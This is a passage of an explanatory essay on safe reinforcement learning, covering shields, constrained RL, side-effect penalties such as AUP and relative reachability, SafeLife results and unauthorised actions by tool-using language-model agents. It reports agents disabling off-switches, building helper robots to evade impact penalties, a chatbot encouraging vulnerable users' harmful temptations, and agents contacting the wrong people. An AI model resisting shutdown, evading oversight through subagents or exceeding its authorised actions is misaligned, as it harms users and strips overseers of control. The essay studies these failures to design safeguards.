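| Simple vehicle, hazards and vases | 20.6, 18.8% | 12.7, 3.4% | 7.9, 2.1% |
| Car, hazards | 17.4, 8.4% | 11.2, 4.4% | 7.6, 0.4% |

Both methods clearly reduced violations on the first two tasks, but they also substantially lowered reward on the second. The shielded agents had fewer violations than the Lagrangian ones on all three tasks, and Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that a fluctuating penalty hindered the Lagrangian agents. But each method had only five runs, and the results varied so much that the difference between the two methods on any of the tasks could be due to chance.

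The theorem doesn't apply to these runs either. The shield allowed a risk of 1% at each of 1,000 steps, and these risks add up to far more than 100%. The results are therefore experimental evidence with no theoretical guarantee.

The shield did better in Seaquest, an old video game in which a submarine rescues divers. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Agents without a constraint scored 2,440 on average and broke the rule 17.9 times per 10,000 steps. The Lagrangian reduced violations to 1.9 but also lowered the score to 580. Agents with RECREG scored 2,700 with 2.5 violations. A shield can reduce reward little or not at all when the agent has many safe ways to do well.

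Goodall and Belardinelli also ran nine smaller tests and say that RECREG achieved the required safety in almost all of them. However, the paper gives the requirement for three of the tests as 99% in one place and 97.5% in another. The version of RECREG that learns the risks directly met the requirement in eight of the nine tests if the figure for those three is 97.5%, but in only five if it is 99%.

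It clearly failed in a simple version of Pac-Man, where the agent had to avoid a ghost with 99% probability while collecting food worth 1 point:

| What the shield knew | Average return | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| The true probabilities | 0.995 | 99.7% |
| A learned model of the game | 0.063 | 98.4% |
| Learned risk estimates, without a model | 0.912 | 89.4% |

When the shield used the true probabilities, the agent was safe and collected nearly all the food. With a learned model, the agent was almost safe enough but collected hardly any food, and with learned risk estimates it collected plenty but often met the ghost. The guarantee depends on a correct model here too. This game has only about 8,000 states.

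Checking every action also takes time. When the shield simulated 10,000 possible futures at each step, the Pac-Man program slowed from about 2,600 steps a second to 27. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* reports that checking every step takes up most of the training time.

### Safe agents that earn nothing

An agent can often meet a safety limit by doing very little. In one of the nine smaller tests, the agent must cross a slippery grid without stepping into lava. Goodall and Belardinelli trained agents with three standard methods that cap average cost, two of which use a Lagrangian. These agents had an average return of zero, though they avoided the lava in 94% to 98% of episodes. RECREG earned 0.998 out of 1 and avoided the lava in 99.8% of episodes. A simple learner with a fixed penalty for violations did just as well, so a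 penalty can work if it is the right size.

In another grid, Goodall and Belardinelli gave the same fixed-penalty learner additional potential-based costs, which penalized it for moving closer to breaking a rule. With one version of these costs, the learner collapsed to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward. A second version, based on how quickly the agent could return to a state with no outstanding requirements under the rule, improved both safety and reward.

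As in the lava grid, the theorem on potential-based shaping doesn't cover what happens during learning. The penalty in this grid multiplies costs by 10, while the reward for reaching a goal is 1. If moving towards danger adds a cost of 0.2, the agent loses 2, twice the reward for reaching the goal. It may get this back later, but an agent that stays away will never learn that. This is a possible explanation, but the experiment doesn't test it.

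The first version of the costs also made RECREG's learning less stable and its final policy worse, but the policy didn't collapse. This may be because RECREG adds the costs only to the backup policy's training, so they can't directly outweigh the task policy's reward. Separating safety from reward seems useful here, although this comparison comes from one small grid.

### When the harm is slow

RECREG's guarantee assumes that the danger of an unsafe action becomes apparent within a fixed number of steps. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a car that can no longer stop in time and soon crashes. In their Safety Gym tests, the shield looked 30 steps ahead, so it would have allowed an action whose harm first appeared after step 30.

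How far ahead a shield must look depends on when the harm becomes unavoidable. The pump breaks after ten hard days, but a shield that counts hard days needs to look only one day ahead, because the operator can still save the pump on the tenth morning by running it gently. A shield against asbestos-related illness would have to look decades ahead, because someone who breathes in the fibres may not become ill until then, when no backup policy can undo the exposure. A regulator can instead treat exposure as the violation, for example by limiting fibres in the air. The shield then needs only a short horizon, but the limit is a proxy, and someone must already know how much exposure is dangerous.

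Constrained RL has a similar weakness when the harm signal misses the harm altogether. The measured harm is then zero, so each update lowers the penalty weight by η times the cap. Once the weight reaches zero, the agent trains exactly as it would without a constraint. If the signal registers the harm a year late, the weight responds to what the agent was doing a year earlier.

Robots that handle objects can cause harm that nobody is measuring. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such robots, describes how a robot can seem competent at every step while hidden risk builds up. For example, a robot might mistake a plastic shelf for a metal one and put a hot pan on it. It moves smoothly, grips the pan gently and never goes near a person, so it stays within every limit on speed, force and distance. The shelf melts after the robot has moved on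 to another task. A barrier function would help only if it included the temperature of the pan and the correct material of the shelf, which the robot had misidentified.

Kim and colleagues find little formal support for the safety of long tasks that involve a lot of physical contact, and few benchmarks for them. The mathematical tools work well for motions that engineers can model accurately, but the example of the car and the wall is unusually easy.

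Developers can also use constrained RL on language models. They train one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is, then maximise average helpfulness while capping average harm. This has an advantage over a single score for overall quality, in which a very helpful answer can make up for a harmful one. Developers can also tighten the cap without asking people to judge all the answers again.

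A cap on average harm still allows a model to harm a few people badly. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot learned to encourage the harmful temptations of 2% of its users while giving the others good advice. If its harm score is 1 for those users and 0 for everyone else, the average is 0.02, which satisfies a cap of 0.05. Separate caps for different groups would help, but only if the developer can identify the vulnerable users.

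The harm score also usually comes from a model that reads one answer at a time. This model can recognise instructions for a weapon, but it may give a zero to each of a hundred kind, reasonable replies that together persuade a lonely person to stop seeing friends. A developer could instead score a whole year of conversations, but training that scorer would require examples of people whose lives got better or worse over the year, and some way to tell how much of the change the chatbot caused.

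## Penalties for lost options

A cap on harm requires a way to measure the harm, but many late harms first appear as a loss of options. If a factory robot breaks a machine, today's output may not change, but nobody can use the machine tomorrow. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises such losses as they happen, before anyone has specified which ones matter.

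The designer gives the agent its task and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but only estimates how well it could do at each if it tried. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, and spilling paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. An action that changes how well the agent could do at many goals will therefore probably affect whatever the designer forgot to mention.

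The penalty for taking action a in state s, with N auxiliary goals, is

penalty(s, a) = (1/N) × the sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is q\* for goal i, the best return the agent could get on that goal after action a. The second term is the best return the agent could get on that goal if it first did nothing for one step. The agent maximises its task reward minus λ times the penalty, where λ is the weight.

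The penalty counts gains as well as losses to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. If someone is about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch improves its prospects for nearly every goal, because it can achieve almost nothing once it is off. A penalty on losses alone would allow this. However, penalizing gains can also discourage useful changes.

### The crate in the corner

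Suppose an agent has to cross a room with a crate in the way. It earns 10 points for reaching the far side and loses 1 for each step. The short route takes 4 steps and pushes the crate into a corner, where the agent can never get it out. The long route takes 6 steps and pushes the crate aside, where the agent can still move it. The short route earns 6 points in total and the long route earns 4, so without a penalty the agent takes the short one.

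Now add three auxiliary goals, and ignore the small changes in their values from walking around:

| Auxiliary goal | Value after doing nothing | Value with the crate in the corner | Value with the crate aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate by the door | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Crate under the window | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Lamp switched on | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average change | – | 5 | 1 |

The short route is now worth 6 − 5λ, the long route 4 − λ, and standing still 0. If λ is below 0.5, the agent pushes the crate into the corner. Between 0.5 and 4 it takes the long route, and above 4 it doesn't move.

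Constrained RL adjusts its Lagrange multiplier using measured harm, but the designer here has no such measurement for adjusting λ. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. In this room, the agent would first take the long route. If only the short route existed, it would stand still until λ fell below 1.2 and then push the crate into the corner. That may be the right choice, since some tasks can't be done without irreversible changes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

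### Compared with what?

Krakovna and colleagues compared several penalties that differ in how they measure a change and in the baseline, the situation with which they compare the present one. Their own measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to all possible states x:

(1/number of states) × the sum over x of max(R(baseline, x) − R(now, x), 0)

R(s, x) is close to 1 if the agent can get quickly from state s to state x, and 0 if it can't get there at all. AUP generalises this by replacing the states with arbitrary goals. An older measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. It failed in a room like the one above because a push in either direction made an exact return impossible, so both routes received the maximum penalty.

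The simplest baseline is the starting state. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner. Once the diner eats it, many earlier states can no longer be reached, so an agent penalised for departing from the starting state takes the sushi off the belt. On a scale where 1 represents the desired behaviour, relative reachability and AUP both scored 0 with this baseline, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

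A second baseline is a world in which the agent never acted. The diner eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. In another test, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent's task is to rescue it. The vase breaks in the world without the agent, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step. With most of the measures, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back.

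The third baseline compares each action with doing nothing for just that step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so putting it back doesn't lower the penalty. Every measure passed both conveyor-belt tests with this baseline.

### Harm that comes after the comparison

A one-step comparison can miss a delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and the agent could still take it off. When the vase later breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that step, so the agent receives little or no penalty.

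Turner and colleagues calculate the effect for an off-switch that the agent has two steps to disable. If the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth 1 per step, and the discount factor is 0.996, staying on for ever is worth 250. Disabling the switch on the first step should therefore be penalized by about 250, but the one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1, because an agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch on the next step.

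To fix this, the program simulates what would happen after each action if the agent did nothing from then on, and compares this with a simulation in which the agent also does nothing on that step. The vase breaks in the first simulation but not in the second, so the program penalizes the action that put it on the belt.

Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at a single later time, so they miss any harm after that. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later steps but discount distant ones, which can still hide a very late harm. Both teams also gave their agents a perfect model of the environment. A real agent would have to learn one, and a harm the model leaves out won't appear in either simulation.

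Doing nothing can also be a bad standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so an agent compared with that driver would not be penalized for spilling coffee on the seats. They suggest comparing the agent with a driver who follows the road, but such a default is hard to define for every task. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) also leaves the choice of default open.

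### From small grids to SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in 2019 on five small grids, with 30 random auxiliary goals. The grids contained, respectively, a crate, a person in the way, an off-switch, a vase on a belt, and a pallet on its way to a person. AUP behaved as intended in all five with simulated inaction, but failed on the off-switch without it. Relative reachability, with a baseline in which the agent had never acted, failed on the off-switch and the vase. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass with their baseline and a penalty on gains, so the tests mainly support those two choices.

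In these tests, the penalty was divided by the total value of the auxiliary goals after the agent does nothing. Finishing the task ends the episode and reduces all those values to zero, so the scaled penalty for finishing equals the penalty's weight, λ. The reward for finishing is 1, so the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

Each grid had only dozens of states and one possible side effect. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test and noted that AUP and similar methods would need more research before they could handle it. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns reward for tasks such as building grey patterns or removing red cells. Green cells, which represent whatever the designer forgot, don't affect the reward. The side-effect score compares the final green cells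 with those that would have been there without the agent. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one pattern adds about 4.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single auxiliary goal. A neural network learned to compress the screen into one number, and the goal was to make this number large. These are the results compared with the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

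| Task | Side-effect score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

This is a good result for a penalty that contains no information about green cells, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. In a second set of runs on the first task, with the same settings but different random levels, the side-effect score was just over half the score without a penalty. The main comparison also tested agents on the levels they had trained on.

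A cruder method, which penalizes any change from the starting state, reduced side effects more than AUP did on two of the tasks, but it also reduced reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned no reward. AUP allows more movement because it gives only a small penalty to changes that the agent can quickly reverse. With the discount factor of 0.97 used here and rewards between 0 and 1, if the agent can get from either of two states to the other in at most two steps, moving between them can change a goal's value by at most about 2, out of a possible 33.

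The penalty's weight mattered in SafeLife too. Raising its final value from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values the agent stopped moving. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on penalties in RL, reports a more extreme case, in which training on a penalty with no reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every run.

### Ways round the penalty

The one-step baseline removes the incentive to undo good effects, but it also removes the incentive to clean up. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping. Leaving the door open is then the default, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted would reward it for closing the door, but could also reward it for returning the shopping. To prevent the return, the designer could reward the agent only for as long as the task remains done, which works if someone can keep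 checking the task.

Building a helper is harder to prevent. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes an agent whose only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button. The agent builds a second robot and programs it to wait two turns, then do whatever serves the main task. The agent's distance from the button never changes, so building the helper incurs no penalty. From then on the agent does nothing, which always has a penalty of zero under the one-step baseline, and the helper acts without restriction.

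Simulating the agent's future behaviour may not prevent this. The agent can program the helper to preserve the agent's options as long as the agent follows the simulated policy, and to act freely once the agent deviates from it. But if the simulated policy is to do nothing, and the agent actually does nothing, the helper never starts acting freely.

The never-acted baseline also restricts the helper, but only partly. If an agent takes a short cut that passes close to the button, it is penalised because it could now press the button sooner. A helper that ignores the agent's orders can take the same short cut without penalty, because the helper's move doesn't improve the agent's access to the button. More generally, the penalty depends on what the agent could do, so an agent can lower it by restricting its own future choices.

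One reply is that a helper has to satisfy a separate condition for each auxiliary goal, which gets harder as the number of goals grows. The essay accepts this but says a capable agent would probably manage it. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) instead proposes a design that puts several safety terms strictly ahead of the task, including an extension of AUP and a term for keeping the off-switch available. He proves a limit on the probability of a safety violation, and the limit also applies to agents that create other agents. It depends on how accurately the system has learned each term, so it would be weak if those estimates were poor for helpers. None of the agents in SafeLife or the small grids could build a helper, so those experiments provide no evidence on this problem.

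The choice of auxiliary goals also matters, though nobody fully understands how. Five random goals were enough in the crate grid. In SafeLife, one goal worked well, but four or eight worked worse. Replacing the trained network with a random formula cut side effects by about half on one task but did little on the others. Turner and colleagues suspect that when an agent destroys things, it makes most goals harder at once, which would explain why one goal can be enough. They also acknowledge that effects far from the agent may not change its prospects at all.

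Another limit of AUP is that the agent must have learned that its action closes off an option, even though no person has to list the harm. Suppose one auxiliary goal for the pump's operator is a job next month that needs nine safe hard days. A single hard day now makes that job impossible without a breakdown, so an agent that knew about wear would receive a penalty on the first morning. But the operator has no gauge and doesn't know that the pump wears out, so his estimate for next month's job stays the same and the penalty is zero.

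A designer can make the auxiliary goals more relevant. Turner and colleagues suggest first training an agent to handle vases, to clean and to make widgets, then using what it has learned about those tasks to calculate the penalty in a more ambitious job. The designer then has to choose which areas matter, but doesn't have to list every way of damaging them.

### Language-model agents

Unlisted side effects are now a practical problem for language models that use tools. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The agent did something unauthorised, such as contacting the wrong person, in 15.2% of runs overall and 38.8% of runs where the request was ambiguous. Among models that completed similar shares of the tasks, some did such damage up to 4.7 times as often as others. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), coding agents averaged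 over 95% accuracy on their tasks, but only 37% of attempts succeeded safely. Both papers chose tasks likely to expose the problem, so it may be less common in ordinary use.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's formula for such agents by replacing the values of auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be small language models. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for a safe fallback. The program adjusts the penalty's weight after each action to hold harm at a target rate, much like a Lagrange multiplier. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm converges to the target or below, provided that the fallback is harmless and the overseers can distinguish it from other actions.

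They tested this on text adventures with moral choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five overseers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for qualities such as honesty and fairness. These are averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game:

| Setting | Avoidable violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
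| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest option | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about 40% with no visible loss of reward, although rewards varied a lot between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also identified the violations, so the figures depend on its judgement.

This version loses AUP's main advantage, because someone now has to define the harm and detect it. The proof allows for delayed detection, but if violations are detected 100 steps late, the guaranteed limit over 1,000 steps rises by 10 percentage points. Overman and Bayati also say that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

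Other researchers look directly at whether an action can be undone. *POLAR* (2026) scores an agent's tool calls by how fully other calls could reverse them. A call with an exact inverse keeps its full score, a call that can be undone at a loss keeps part of it, and a call with irreversible or external effects gets zero. For example, a booking might score 0.8 if cancelling it refunds 80% of the price. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that a common standard for connecting agents to tools already lets developers mark a tool as destructive, but the label is only advisory.

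These scores are much easier to calculate than attainable utilities, but an action can be reversible and still do harm. An agent can make a private file public and then private again an hour later, by which time someone may have copied it.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that irreversible actions limit which corrections are possible later, which makes them especially harmful early in a long task. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model or planner can't make a completed action easier to undo, so developers should change the tools or postpone the irreversible steps. For example, a delete command could move files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days. If the agent deleted the wrong file, someone who noticed within that time could restore it.
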